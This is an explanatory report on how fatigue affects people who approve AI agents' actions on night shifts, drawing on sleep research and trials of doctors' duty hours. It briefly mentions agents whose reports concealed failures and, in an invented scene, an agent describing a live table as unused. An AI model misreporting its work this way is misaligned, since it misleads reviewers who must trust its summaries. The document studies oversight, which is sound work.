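# Fatigue, shift length and the reliability of people who supervise AI agents around the clock

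## Supervising agents at all hours, and why doctors' hours are the comparison

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. An agent that can fix a bug can usually also delete a file or spend money, so many organisations make some of its actions wait for a reviewer, a person who approves, rejects or stops them. Agents can run all night, but reviewers get tired. Hospitals have the same problem, and have argued for about forty years over whether patients are safer with a tired doctor who knows the case or a rested one who has just arrived.

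### A night at the approval gate

Suppose a software company has an agent move its customer records to a new database overnight. The agent reads code, writes changes and runs tests without asking anyone. Before it touches a live system, it must stop at an approval gate and wait for a reviewer's decision. The reviewer works from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., when a colleague takes over.

At 3 a.m. a reviewer has eleven requests in her queue. Ten look like the ones she has approved all evening: restart a test server, install a package, read a log. The eleventh is to delete a table that the agent's note describes as an unused copy. The table was unused at nine o'clock, but at ten the agent, with her approval, pointed the billing system at it as a temporary fix. She will reject the deletion if she remembers this. Approving it would be a miss, meaning a bad action that got through. She could guard against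 misses by questioning every request, but each good action she holds up is a false alarm, and enough of those would leave the agent idle until morning.

She could also leave the eleventh request for her colleague, who will have slept but won't know what happened at ten o'clock unless she tells him or he finds it in the log.

The scene is invented, but the scale of the work is realistic. The evaluation organisation METR rates agents by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the agent completes on half its attempts. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe those capabilities as getting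 harder to measure. The horizon measures a person's working time, not the agent's running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent that kept up that pace through a twelve-hour shift would give one reviewer several shifts' worth of an engineer's decisions to check.

Agents also run for longer than they used to. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on." Each has its own cloud computer and keeps working between chats (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*), but the user still approves every purchase.

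The reviewer's job may not shrink as agents improve. The escalation rate, the share of an agent's actions that go to a reviewer, may well fall, but the remaining cases could be harder. METR (2026) cautioned that an agent needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways and need more human labour for each intervention. It also pointed out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, far above the 50% used for the headline time horizon.

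According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a person reviewing an agent's requests has to judge each one as an expert in the task, foresee side effects, follow a plan across many steps and remember what the agent has already done. Most of the information the reviewer needs comes in long, dense logs that agents generate faster than anyone can read them. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but Mitchell and colleagues criticize such frameworks for barely addressing whether a person can provide it at every decision point.

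The position paper also makes a stronger claim, that overseeing agents wears away the abilities oversight needs. This claim rests on older research on automation, early studies of people using AI tools, and developers' accounts of their own boredom, none of which measured reviewers through a night shift. The paper's description of the job is better supported, and it is enough to show that alertness and memory matter.

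### Four conditions that people call fatigue

At 3 a.m. the reviewer might say she is tired. She could mean any of four things, and they call for different remedies.

One is time awake. She got up at nine in the morning, so she has been awake for 18 hours and will have been awake for 22 by the end of her shift. Shift length is a poor guide to this. If she had slept until five in the afternoon, she would have been awake for only 14 hours at the end of the same twelve-hour shift.

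Sleep debt builds up over days. If a supervisor needs eight hours of sleep a night and has had six on each of the last five nights, she starts her shift ten hours short. Capping the length of a single shift does little to help her. A cap on weekly hours, or a minimum rest between shifts, gives her a chance to catch up, though she may not use the time to sleep.

The body's internal clock also reduces alertness in the small hours, even in someone who slept well the day before, so a reviewer who starts fresh at 11 p.m. will still be less alert at 4 a.m. No shift schedule in a single city avoids this. A company could give the night hours to reviewers in a time zone where it is afternoon, but that would add another handover.

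This report uses "sleep-related fatigue" to cover time awake, sleep debt and the night-time low. Approval fatigue is a separate condition, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after many similar ones, and a well-rested person can have it during the day. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it develops because agents keep prompting users, who keep approving so that the work can continue and after a while stop paying close attention to what they approve. More sleep would not obviously help, but fewer requests might, as might requests that differ enough from each other to need reading.

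Confusing these explanations leads to bad fixes. Suppose the reviewer hastily approves the deletion at 3 a.m., and the company responds by cutting shifts from twelve hours to eight. If she had stopped reading because the previous 140 requests were harmless, her replacement will face the same queue and may well stop reading too. A hasty approval late in a night shift fits all four explanations, so telling them apart requires experiments that vary one factor at a time.

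### Rest against continuity

When the colleague arrives at seven, the two reviewers carry out a handoff, the transfer of information and responsibility from one person to the next at a change of shift. They give up continuity, which means having the same person follow a case from start to finish. They could lose the fact about the billing system at any handoff, and shorter shifts require more handoffs. With one person on duty at a time, 24-hour shifts need one a day, twelve-hour shifts need two and eight-hour shifts need three.

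A tired reviewer may fail to remember something relevant, while an alert one may never have known it. Shortening shifts reduces the first problem but gives the second more chances to occur. Either can lead a reviewer to approve a deletion they should have rejected, so a company that only counts bad approvals will not learn which problem it has.

Limits on working hours can also increase workload, the number of patients, cases or requests per person on duty. Shortening shifts doesn't change workload if everyone still works the same hours per week. But capping weekly hours increases it unless the employer hires more people, because fewer reviewers are on duty at any given moment to handle the same queue. The reviewers are better rested but have less time for each request. This has happened in hospitals, where critics of the limits on doctors' hours point out that trainees often see more patients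 than before in less time.

The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that spread long-running or high-stakes oversight over several people so that each can rest. This is a sensible direction, but it leaves open how long a shift should be, which anyone drawing up a roster has to decide.

Hospitals are the obvious comparison because patients still need care when a doctor's shift ends. Airlines and haulage firms also limit working hours, but a flight or a delivery mostly ends with the shift. Doctors also know things that the notes leave out, such as how a patient looked at midnight or why someone stopped a treatment. There is also a lot of research on doctors' hours. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) found 108 studies of shorter shifts for trainee doctors,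 but only eight were randomized trials, and it rated most of the 108 at high risk of bias.

The comparison is imperfect, and some of the differences favour the reviewer. A patient with a failing heart cannot wait for the next shift, but an agent that needs approval often can, and the only harm is a delay. Agents also leave logs far more complete than any hospital chart, though their own summaries of those logs are less dependable. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents' reports concealed failures. Part of the case for long medical shifts is educational, since a trainee who follows one patient for 30 hours sees how an illness develops. That argument has much less force for someone approving database changes. In another respect the reviewer is worse off. A doctor examines and treats patients and moves around the ward, while a reviewer may sit for hours making one kind of decision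 about work they are not doing themselves.

### How doctors' hours came to have limits

These doctors are mostly residents, who are in specialist training, and interns, who are in the first year of it. Rules called duty-hour limits cap the length of their shifts and working weeks, and in the United States these rules trace back to one death.

Libby Zion, an 18-year-old student, came to New York Hospital on the night of March 4, 1984, with a fever and strange jerking movements. An intern and a second-year resident examined her but could not find the cause. After consulting her family doctor, they gave her pethidine, an opioid painkiller. She was already taking phenelzine, an antidepressant. The resident went to sleep in a neighbouring building, and the intern, who was covering about 40 patients, went to see the others. When nurses told her that Zion was growing more agitated, the intern ordered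 restraints and a sedative by phone. By 6:30 a.m. Zion's temperature had reached 42 °C. She died of cardiac arrest soon after.

Her father, the lawyer and writer Sidney Zion, blamed overworked trainees and campaigned on that basis for years, but the record is much less clear. Most accounts now attribute the death to serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction that pethidine and phenelzine can cause together. But the hospital's autopsy found traces of cocaine and later tests found none, so the cause stayed in dispute through a decade of proceedings. Heads of medicine at several prominent medical schools testified that they had never heard of the interaction between the two drugs. A state hearing committee found no support for any of the 38 charges against the two doctors, but the state's Board of Regents censured them anyway. An appeals court cleared them in 1991. In 1995 a civil jury decided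 that the two trainees and the family doctor had contributed to the death by prescribing the wrong drug. The jury also found the hospital negligent for leaving an intern alone with 40 patients, but concluded that this negligence had not directly contributed to the death.

This is weak evidence about long hours, because a fully rested doctor who had never heard of the interaction would probably have written the same prescription. The facts point at least as much to workload, limited supervision, and orders given by phone based on someone else's description of the patient. Someone who approves an agent's action based on the agent's summary is in a similar position to the doctor on the phone.

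New York's health commissioner appointed a panel under Bertrand Bell, a physician already known for criticising how little supervision trainees received. The panel recommended shorter hours and the presence of senior doctors at all times, and New York adopted both recommendations in 1989. People mainly remember the shorter hours. Some hospitals complied by bringing in separate doctors for the night, which let trainees sleep but meant that patients saw a new doctor every evening.

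The main limits since then are these:

| From | Where | Working week | Longest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | New York State | 80 hours | 24 hours |
| 2003 | United States | 80 hours, averaged over four weeks | 24 hours, plus up to 6 for specific duties |
| 2009 | European Union, health care | 48 hours, averaged over 26 weeks for trainees | about 13 hours, because each day must include 11 hours of unbroken rest |
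| 2011 | United States | 80 hours | 16 hours for interns; 24 plus a short extension for other residents |
| 2017 | United States | 80 hours | 24 hours for all residents, plus up to 4 for handing over and finishing notes |

The national limits on American residents' hours are set by the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits training programmes, and not by federal law. The ACGME's ultimate penalty is to withdraw a programme's accreditation, after which its residents can no longer qualify as specialists through it. Residents therefore have a reason not to report hours over the limit, and under-reporting is well documented. As a result, the hours residents actually worked may have changed less than the rules did.

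The Institute of Medicine recommended a 16-hour shift limit in 2008, and the ACGME adopted it in 2011 for interns only, then dropped it in 2017. Daitch and colleagues attribute the reversal to evidence of disrupted teams, more handoffs and inflexible schedules. The ACGME also cited a large randomized trial in which surgical patients fared no worse under looser rules. Daitch and colleagues' account, published in September 2025, lists no later American change, and the 2017 rule appears to be still in force in 2026. It permits what researchers call an extended shift, a work period of 24 hours or more.

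Europe adopted much shorter hours and has kept them, although individual doctors can opt out of the 48-hour weekly limit and many feel pressure to work beyond it. Israel has also begun to shorten hours, with selected hospitals recently cutting residents' shifts from 26 hours to 19.

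## Laboratory experiments on sleep loss, time of day and long watches

In a laboratory, researchers can vary one cause of fatigue at a time. They can keep people awake for three days, or limit them to six hours in bed for two weeks, and test them every two hours throughout. Other experiments, which began with wartime radar operators, measure the effects of long periods of watching on people who have slept normally.

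### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Most explanations of alertness start from the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély published in 1982. In this model, sleep pressure rises while a person is awake and falls during sleep. A clock in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, produces a daily rhythm in the drive to stay awake. According to *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance* (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005), that drive is strongest in the early evening and weakest in the early morning. Subtracting sleep pressure from the drive to stay awake gives a rough prediction of how alert someone will be.

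During the day, sleep pressure and the drive to stay awake both rise and roughly offset each other, so a person who got up at 7 a.m. may feel much the same at 6 p.m. as at noon. Late in the evening, the drive starts to fall while the pressure keeps rising, which helps people in bed fall asleep but makes those at work sleepier by the hour.

A reviewer on a 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift therefore starts near her best and finishes near her worst. *Does our sleep debt affect patients' safety?* (Tewari, Soliz and colleagues, 2011) puts the main period of night-time sleepiness between 3 and 7 a.m., the last third of her shift. If she got up at 9 a.m., she has also been awake for at least 18 hours by then. A colleague on the 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. shift works just as long without this combination of night-time sleepiness and long wakefulness.

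Time awake and time of day advance together during an ordinary night without sleep, so such a night cannot separate the two processes. To separate them, researchers have volunteers live without clocks or daylight on "days" much longer than 24 hours, so that each stretch of wakefulness falls at a different point in the body's rhythm. In Boston, volunteers spent three weeks on 43-hour days, with 33 hours awake and 10 in bed, or about five and a half hours in bed for every 24. Even late in the experiment, they performed almost normally just after a ten-hour sleep. But their performance then declined faster with each hour awake than it had in the first week, and most steeply when those hours fell in the body's night. A reviewer who has one long sleep after a week of too little may likewise seem fine at the start of a night shift but perform poorly by the end.

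The two-process model is still the standard framework after forty years, as Borbély (2022) describes in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reviews four decades of human experiments and finds some results that support the model and others that contradict it. *Treatise on an alternative perspective on the two-process model of sleep regulation* proposes two sleep-wake processes of roughly equal strength, in place of sleep pressure that a clock holds in check. These disagreements are about mechanism and don't affect the finding that people do worst when they have been awake for a long time and it is early morning.

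### Counting lapses

The usual measure of alertness in these experiments is the psychomotor vigilance task. A person watches a box on a screen for ten minutes and presses a button as fast as possible each time a counter appears in it, which happens at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. A rested adult usually takes about a quarter of a second. A response that takes half a second or more counts as a lapse, and a press before the counter appears counts as a false start. The task is dull and tests only attention, but people barely improve at it with practice, so a worse score on Thursday than on Monday means that something has changed. The task is still in use, and *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* (2026) relied on it to detect drowsiness.

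Van Dongen and Dinges describe an experiment in which 13 young men took the test every two hours while staying awake for 88 hours. Lapses were rare on the first day but increased each day after that, and were always worse at night than in the daytime, as the two-process model predicts. Another 13 men went through the same 88 hours with a two-hour nap every twelve hours, and their performance declined much less. However, they did badly for a while after waking, especially at night, an effect known as sleep inertia. A reviewer woken from a doze at 4 a.m. for an urgent approval is therefore likely to perform badly.

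Tired people respond late and miss signals. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention*, they also respond more often when there is no signal, and their performance declines faster within a single test. Van Dongen and Dinges report that a 20-minute test produces far more than twice as many lapses as a 10-minute one.

People also differ in how well they cope with sleep loss. When 19 adults stayed awake for 36 hours on two occasions, weeks apart, those who coped well the first time also coped well the second time. Stable differences between individuals accounted for 67.5% of the variation in scores. Performance during the normal waking day explained less than a quarter of the differences between people later in the night, so a company could not pick good night reviewers by testing applicants in the afternoon. A single test at night would not be enough either, because the people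 whose attention held up best did not always maintain their working memory best.

### The comparison with alcohol

The most quoted finding about sleep loss comes from *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997). Forty people took a test of hand-eye coordination through a night without sleep and, on a separate occasion, while drinking. After 17 hours awake, they performed as they did with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. Accounts of the study differ on how many hours awake were equivalent to 0.10%. Tewari and colleagues give 24, while *The impact of sleep deprivation in resident physicians* gives 28.

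By this measure, a reviewer who gets up at 9 a.m. is as impaired at 2 a.m. as someone past the drink-driving limit. The basic result has held up, but the number of hours awake that matches a given amount of alcohol depends on the test. When researchers gave a wider set of tests to 39 transport workers and soldiers, most scores were as bad after 17 to 19 hours awake as at a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. Scores for grammatical reasoning and memory search fell by only 5% to 10% over the night, too little for a useful comparison with alcohol. The averages also left out people who never got as bad as they had been after drinking, who made up more than half the group on some measures of accuracy.

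*Ethanol and sleep loss* compared four doses of each and found the same inconsistency. An hour of lost sleep slowed reactions about as much as a gram of alcohol per kilogram of body weight, but was 2.7 times as powerful in making people fall asleep during the day. *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness* (Falleti, Maruff and colleagues, 2003) also criticised the earlier comparisons because people get better at tests by repeating them, which hides some of the harm, and because the choice of statistic affects the result.

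Reasoning held up better than attention. A reviewer at 3 a.m. may therefore still be able to work out whether a deletion is safe if she stops to think, but she is less likely to notice that she ought to stop.

### Two weeks of short nights

Shift workers more typically have a run of short nights than a single night awake. In 2003 Van Dongen, Dinges and their co-workers published the experiment that most later work on sleep debt refers to. Healthy young adults lived in the laboratory and spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights. Lapses in attention stayed rare in the eight-hour group, kept increasing across the two weeks in the six-hour group, and increased faster in the four-hour group. By the end, the people on six hours or less had deficits equal to those after one or two nights without sleep.

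The participants did not know their performance was declining. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose in the first few days and then hardly changed, while their test scores kept getting worse. The ratings did not clearly differ between people on four hours of sleep and people on six. Asking reviewers whether they feel fit for a shift is therefore a poor check on sleep debt.

The results were also awkward for the simple two-process model, and a little arithmetic shows why. In the version that Daan, Beersma and Borbély published in 1984, sleep pressure *S* lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 during waking and 0 during sleep, in each case exponentially:

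- after *t* hours awake, *S* = 1 − (1 − *S*₀) × e^(−*t*/18.2)
- after *t* hours asleep, *S* = *S*₀ × e^(−*t*/4.2)

Here *S*₀ is the pressure at the start of the period. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has a pressure of about 0.62 at bedtime and about 0.09 on waking. If that person switches to six hours, bedtime pressure rises to 0.68 after the first short night and 0.69 after the second, then stays there, because sleep removes pressure faster when the pressure is higher. According to this model, people should adjust to six-hour nights within days, but in the experiment they were still getting worse in the second week.

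The experimenters found that lapses rose with the running total of hours awake beyond about 15.8 a day. A reviewer who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18 hours a day, a little over two hours past that threshold. Her total excess reaches about 11 hours after five days and about 30 after two weeks. Van Dongen and Dinges also suggest that short nights may gradually make people more sensitive to sleep loss, and say they could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

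It is less certain that the decline continues without limit. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) tested 66 volunteers who spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. Lapses rose steadily in the three-hour group, but reaction speed in the five- and seven-hour groups dropped and then seemed to level off. In both experiments, people on moderately short nights performed below their rested level and recovered slowly. Two nights of seven hours in bed brought people almost back to normal after 88 hours awake, but two nights of eight hours were not enough after two weeks of short nights. A weekend off may therefore be too short to recover from two weeks of night shifts.

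This kind of harm is easy to miss in practice. The 2003 experiment included an adding and subtracting test, at which rested people improve with repetition. People on four hours a night hardly improved during the two weeks, but they scored no lower at the end than at the start. Their deficit was apparent only in comparison with the eight-hour group, which had improved steadily. A new reviewer who is short of sleep while learning the job could similarly fail to improve, and her manager would not notice a problem.

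### Tired doctors in the laboratory

None of these volunteers were doing skilled work, and doctors have sometimes argued that their training and motivation protect them from the effects of fatigue. In 1971 the psychiatrist Richard Friedman and his colleagues tested this on 14 interns, who had to pick out abnormal heartbeats on an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Each intern did the test after a night's sleep and again after an extended shift. They made almost twice as many errors after the shift. They also reported feeling sadder, less energetic and less warm towards other people.

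The exact ratio is unreliable with only 14 interns, and research of that period rarely controlled for time of day or for sleep debt in the "rested" condition. But the task is closer to reviewing an agent's work than any other task in this literature, because the intern searches a long machine-produced record for the few places where something is wrong.

Ingrid Philibert's meta-analysis of 2005 pooled 60 studies with 959 doctors and 1,028 other people. After a night without sleep, overall performance fell by nearly one standard deviation, which puts the average tired person at about the 16th percentile of rested people. On clinical tasks the drop was more than 1.5 standard deviations, or about the 7th percentile. (Osborne and Parshuram (2014), in *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety*, quote the larger number as if it applied to tests of every kind.)

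Doctors appeared to lose less than other people did. This could mean that they cope better or, as Philibert explained it, that the doctors in the rested groups were short of sleep too. A study of 11 trainee anaesthetists, described by Tewari and colleagues, supports Philibert's explanation. The researchers measured how quickly the trainees fell asleep when lying down in the daytime, where anything over ten minutes is normal. The trainees took 4.9 minutes the morning after a 24-hour shift, and 6.7 minutes on their ordinary schedule, with no night duty for at least two days. They reached the normal range, at 12 minutes, only after four nights of as much sleep as they could get. If ordinary working doctors are this sleepy, experiments that use them as the rested comparison will understate the effect of sleep loss.

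### Long watches

People also miss things after a good night's sleep. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols failed to report signals that were visible on their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face one step a second. It took a double step twelve times in each half hour, and the watcher had to press a key each time.

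In Mackworth's two-hour watches, people missed about 16% of the double steps of a clock pointer in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. This fall in the detection of rare signals over a period of watching is called the vigilance decrement. Most of the drop came within the first hour, so shortening a shift from twelve hours to eight would not prevent it. The decline did not appear when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

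Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, distinguishes two reasons a watcher might miss more signals, lower sensitivity and a higher decision threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well someone can tell a signal from its absence. The decision threshold is how much evidence they want before they report a signal. Lower sensitivity leads to more mistakes at any given threshold, while a higher threshold leads to more missed signals but fewer false alarms.

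Psychologists have argued ever since over which of these causes the decrement. Work in the 1960s suggested that people mostly raise their thresholds as they learn how rare the signals are. Raja Parasuraman argued in 1979 that sensitivity does fall, but mainly when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found evidence for both, along with moments when people were not paying attention.

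Researchers also disagree about why attention fails. Some blame boredom, arguing that the task demands so little that the mind wanders. Others argue that constant watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can restore them, and they point out that people describe these tasks as stressful and effortful. The boredom explanation would favour giving a reviewer more engaging work, while the resource explanation would favour giving her a break. Mackworth's half-hour rests worked, but that result fits either explanation.

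A reviewer who watches an agent's log scroll past, ready to stop the agent, is doing something very like the clock test. The test is less like the work of a reviewer at an approval gate, who gets a prompt for each request and has to answer it. She can't miss a request by looking away, but she can still misjudge it.

### Rare targets

People who have to answer every prompt can still miss targets, especially when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects and say whether each picture contained one. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The pictures were no harder when tools were rare, but people stopped looking sooner because the answer was nearly always no.

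Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were slips of the finger. When they let people take back their last answer, most of the effect went away. Wolfe's group then used harder images that resembled airport baggage scans, and people still missed rare targets even when they could correct their answers. An undo button would therefore catch some hasty approvals, but probably not those where the reviewer never saw the problem. With the baggage scans, false alarms fell as misses rose, which indicates a higher threshold for reporting a target more than a loss of sensitivity.

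Most of the actions an agent submits to a reviewer are harmless, as are most bags in security screening. If one action in a hundred is bad, the laboratory result suggests that even a rested, conscientious reviewer will miss a larger share of the bad ones than she would in a training exercise where half are bad.

### The same misses for different reasons

Suppose each request strikes the reviewer as more or less dangerous, and that this impression can be put on a scale. Harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average d′, both with a standard deviation of 1. She rejects anything above her threshold. The miss rate is then the share of harmful requests that fall below the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones above it. The numbers here are invented:

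| Reviewer | d′ | Threshold | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 3.0 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tired | 2.0 | 1.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Habituated | 3.0 | 2.5 | 30.9% | 0.6% |

The tired reviewer has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The habituated reviewer can still tell them apart, but after hundreds of harmless requests she wants much stronger evidence before she objects. Out of 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, each will approve about three harmful ones, but the tired reviewer will hold up about 66 harmless requests and the habituated one about 6. A company that counts only bad approvals would miss this difference.

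Telling the habituated reviewer to be stricter can bring her back to the fresh reviewer's results, but the tired reviewer needs to sleep or be replaced. She could match the fresh reviewer's 6.7% miss rate only by lowering her threshold to 0.5, and she would then hold up about 305 harmless requests.

The effects of real sleepiness are probably worse than the middle row shows. The transport workers and soldiers also did a version of Mackworth's clock test, and between 7 p.m. and 5 a.m. their misses rose by more than 40% and their false alarms tripled. Because both rose, their sensitivity must have fallen.

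Approval fatigue in the full sense, where someone stops reading, is harder to identify. If a fresh reviewer approved a quarter of her requests unread and judged the rest as carefully as before, she would miss 30% of the harmful ones and hold up 5% of the harmless ones. Those figures are much closer to the tired reviewer's than to the habituated one's. The time she spends on each request would be a better clue than her error rates.

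Raising the threshold can also be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 3 and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting both kinds equally. Her best threshold is 1.5 when half the requests are harmful, but about 3.0 when one in a hundred is harmful, and at 3.0 she approves half of the harmful requests. To justify staying at 1.5 in the second case, she has to regard a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems about right for a deleted billing table, but a queue of harmless requests won't remind her how bad a miss would be.

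### From ten-minute tests to real shifts

Pressing a button when a counter appears is very different from running a hospital ward or a database migration. Mistakes on laboratory tasks have no consequences, and participants cannot slow down, check with a colleague or leave the hard part until morning. Professionals do all of these, so some of the impairment measured in the laboratory may never harm a patient. Osborne and Parshuram argue that inexperience, heavy workload and poor supervision contribute to more medical errors than fatigue does, and that several other things must happen before a slower reaction time leads to an injury.

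More realistic experiments only partly close the gap between laboratory tests and outcomes at work. Tewari and colleagues describe one in which twelve trainee anaesthetists each ran a four-hour simulated operation twice, once well rested and once after at least 25 hours awake. Even in this setting, they were visibly sleepy and slower to respond to prompts when tired. But slower responses don't by themselves show that a patient would have been harmed. Researchers later measured residents' attention during actual shifts, and others have tracked the quality of people's decisions over a whole working day.

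Laboratory experiments can also underestimate how much fatigue impairs reviewers. Volunteers know they are being tested, the tests are short, and almost anyone can rouse themselves for ten minutes. A reviewer in the eleventh hour of an uneventful night shift doesn't have the same reason to make an effort.

These experiments leave out knowledge of the case. In the vigilance task, nothing that happened at ten o'clock helps with the signal at three, so a fresh person will always do better than a tired one, and nothing is lost by swapping them. Replacing the reviewer with the billing table is different, because she knows something that her replacement does not.

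## Randomized trials of doctors' schedules

Shortening doctors' shifts can change rest, continuity of care and workload at once. Four American trials measured the combined effect by randomly assigning doctors, hospital units or whole training programmes to schedules with or without long shifts. Doctors on shorter shifts made fewer errors in the earliest trial and more in the latest. In the other two, patients did about equally well under either schedule.

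### Two intensive care units in Boston

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules for interns in two ten-bed intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. On the traditional schedule, three interns covered each unit, each staying overnight every third night. Their scheduled weeks averaged 77 to 81 hours, and a shift could last 34 hours if a clinic followed a night on call. The new schedule split the long shift between two interns, one working from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and the other from 9 p.m. to 1 p.m. the next day, so scheduled shifts lasted at most about 16 hours. Interns could also sleep in the afternoon before a night shift, which lowers sleep pressure and should make the night-time low in alertness milder.

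Shorter hours for three interns would have left gaps in cover, so the researchers added a fourth. To try to protect continuity, they overlapped the day and night shifts by an hour for a handoff supervised by a senior resident, and gave interns a computerized sign-out template listing what to tell the next person. They had originally planned to use a "night float", a doctor who covers only nights, but dropped the idea because such doctors often know the patients less well and may be short of sleep themselves.

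Each intern worked three weeks on each schedule, in a different unit each time, with schedules randomly matched to units. Physicians followed the interns day and night for a total of 5,888 hours and noted apparent mistakes. Nurses read the charts for incidents the observers had missed. Two other physicians, who did not know the intern's schedule, then decided whether each incident was a serious medical error, meaning one that causes harm or has substantial potential to cause it. In one case, an intern got a patient's fluid balance wrong by a factor of 100 and described the patient as stable. The patient had taken in two litres too much, and a nurse who noticed the laboured breathing asked for the patient to be checked again.

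These were the rates per 1,000 patient-days, where a patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day:

| | Long shifts | Short shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Interns' serious errors | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| of which medication errors | 99.7 | 82.5 |
| of which diagnostic errors | 18.6 | 3.3 |
| Preventable injuries from interns' errors | 20.9 | 16.5 |
| Serious errors by all staff | 193.2 | 158.4 |
| Preventable injuries from all staff's errors | 38.6 | 38.5 |

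Interns made 36% more serious errors on the long schedule than on the short one, which is equivalent to 26% fewer on the short schedule. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* later gave the reduction as 36%, which is actually the size of the increase. Other staff made no more errors when interns worked short shifts, so the interns' mistakes had not moved to their seniors.

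Diagnostic errors include mistakes in examining a patient and in ordering or interpreting tests. Diagnosis is probably the part of an intern's job most like a reviewer's, and the gap between long and short shifts was widest there. But the ratio of 5.6 to 1 comes from 24 errors on long shifts and 3 on short ones, so its exact size is unreliable.

The published P values also look too small. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the schedules made no difference, and the paper reports one below 0.001 for interns' errors overall and 0.03 for medication errors. Interns made 176 errors in 1,294 patient-days on long shifts and 91 in 909 on short ones. A standard two-sample test on these counts gives a P value of about 0.01, and the same test on medication errors gives about 0.16. Even these values are too small, because the test treats each error as independent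 when a small group of interns made all of them. The overall difference is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper reports.

The observers knew which schedule each intern was on, so they could have looked harder for mistakes after a long night. Having other physicians judge the incidents can reduce this bias only in the incidents that the observers wrote down.

In a companion paper, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures*, Lockley, Cronin and colleagues (2004) measured sleep and attention in 20 interns. The interns averaged 84.9 hours of work a week on the traditional schedule and 65.4 on the new one. On the new schedule they slept 5.8 hours more a week, which was less than a third of the time freed. They also had less than half as many attentional failures during nights on call, which the researchers identified from slow rolling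 eye movements while the interns were awake and at work. The units did not lose staff time, since three interns working 84.9 hours supply about 255 hours a week and four working 65.4 hours supply about 262.

According to Landrigan and colleagues, the handoffs went less well than planned, and the interns never fully adopted the template. Some teams signed out properly every evening, but on others the night intern often lacked details about patients who had arrived that day and described them badly on the morning round. Staff widely believed that communication had become a problem. Errors still fell, which suggests that in these units rest prevented more errors than poor handoffs caused. Landrigan and colleagues warned that other hospitals might not see the same result, since any cut in hours means either more patients per doctor or more handoffs.

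The trial changed shift length and weekly hours together, so its results don't show which mattered. It also tested longer hours than American rules now allow. On the traditional schedule, 17 of the 20 interns in the sleep study worked more than 80 hours a week. Even the short shifts ran to 16 hours, so the trial offers little help to an employer choosing between eight-hour and twelve-hour shifts for a reviewer.

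### Surgical patients under looser rules

By 2014, American rules capped interns' shifts at 16 hours, and surgeons in particular complained that trainees had to leave in the middle of an operation. The FIRST trial (Flexibility in Duty Hour Requirements for Surgical Trainees) tested whether lifting the cap would harm patients. Bilimoria and colleagues, who published the results in 2016, randomly assigned 117 general surgery programmes to the standard rules or to flexible ones. Flexible programmes could set their own shift lengths and rest periods between shifts, but they had to keep to the 80-hour week.

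FIRST was a noninferiority trial. Most trials are designed to detect a difference, but a noninferiority trial tests whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a set amount, called the noninferiority margin. Researchers choose the margin in advance as the largest worsening they consider acceptable.

Soon's *Why Do the Doctor Duty-Hour Trials Disagree?* (2026), a summary by a company that sells scheduling software, gives the main results of the FIRST trial. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% died or had a serious complication within 30 days of surgery under flexible rules and 9.0% under standard ones. The odds ratio was 0.96, with a 92% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.06. At the top of that interval, flexible rules would raise a rate of 9.0% to about 9.5%. FIRST met its noninferiority margin and was the trial the ACGME cited when it dropped the 16-hour limit.

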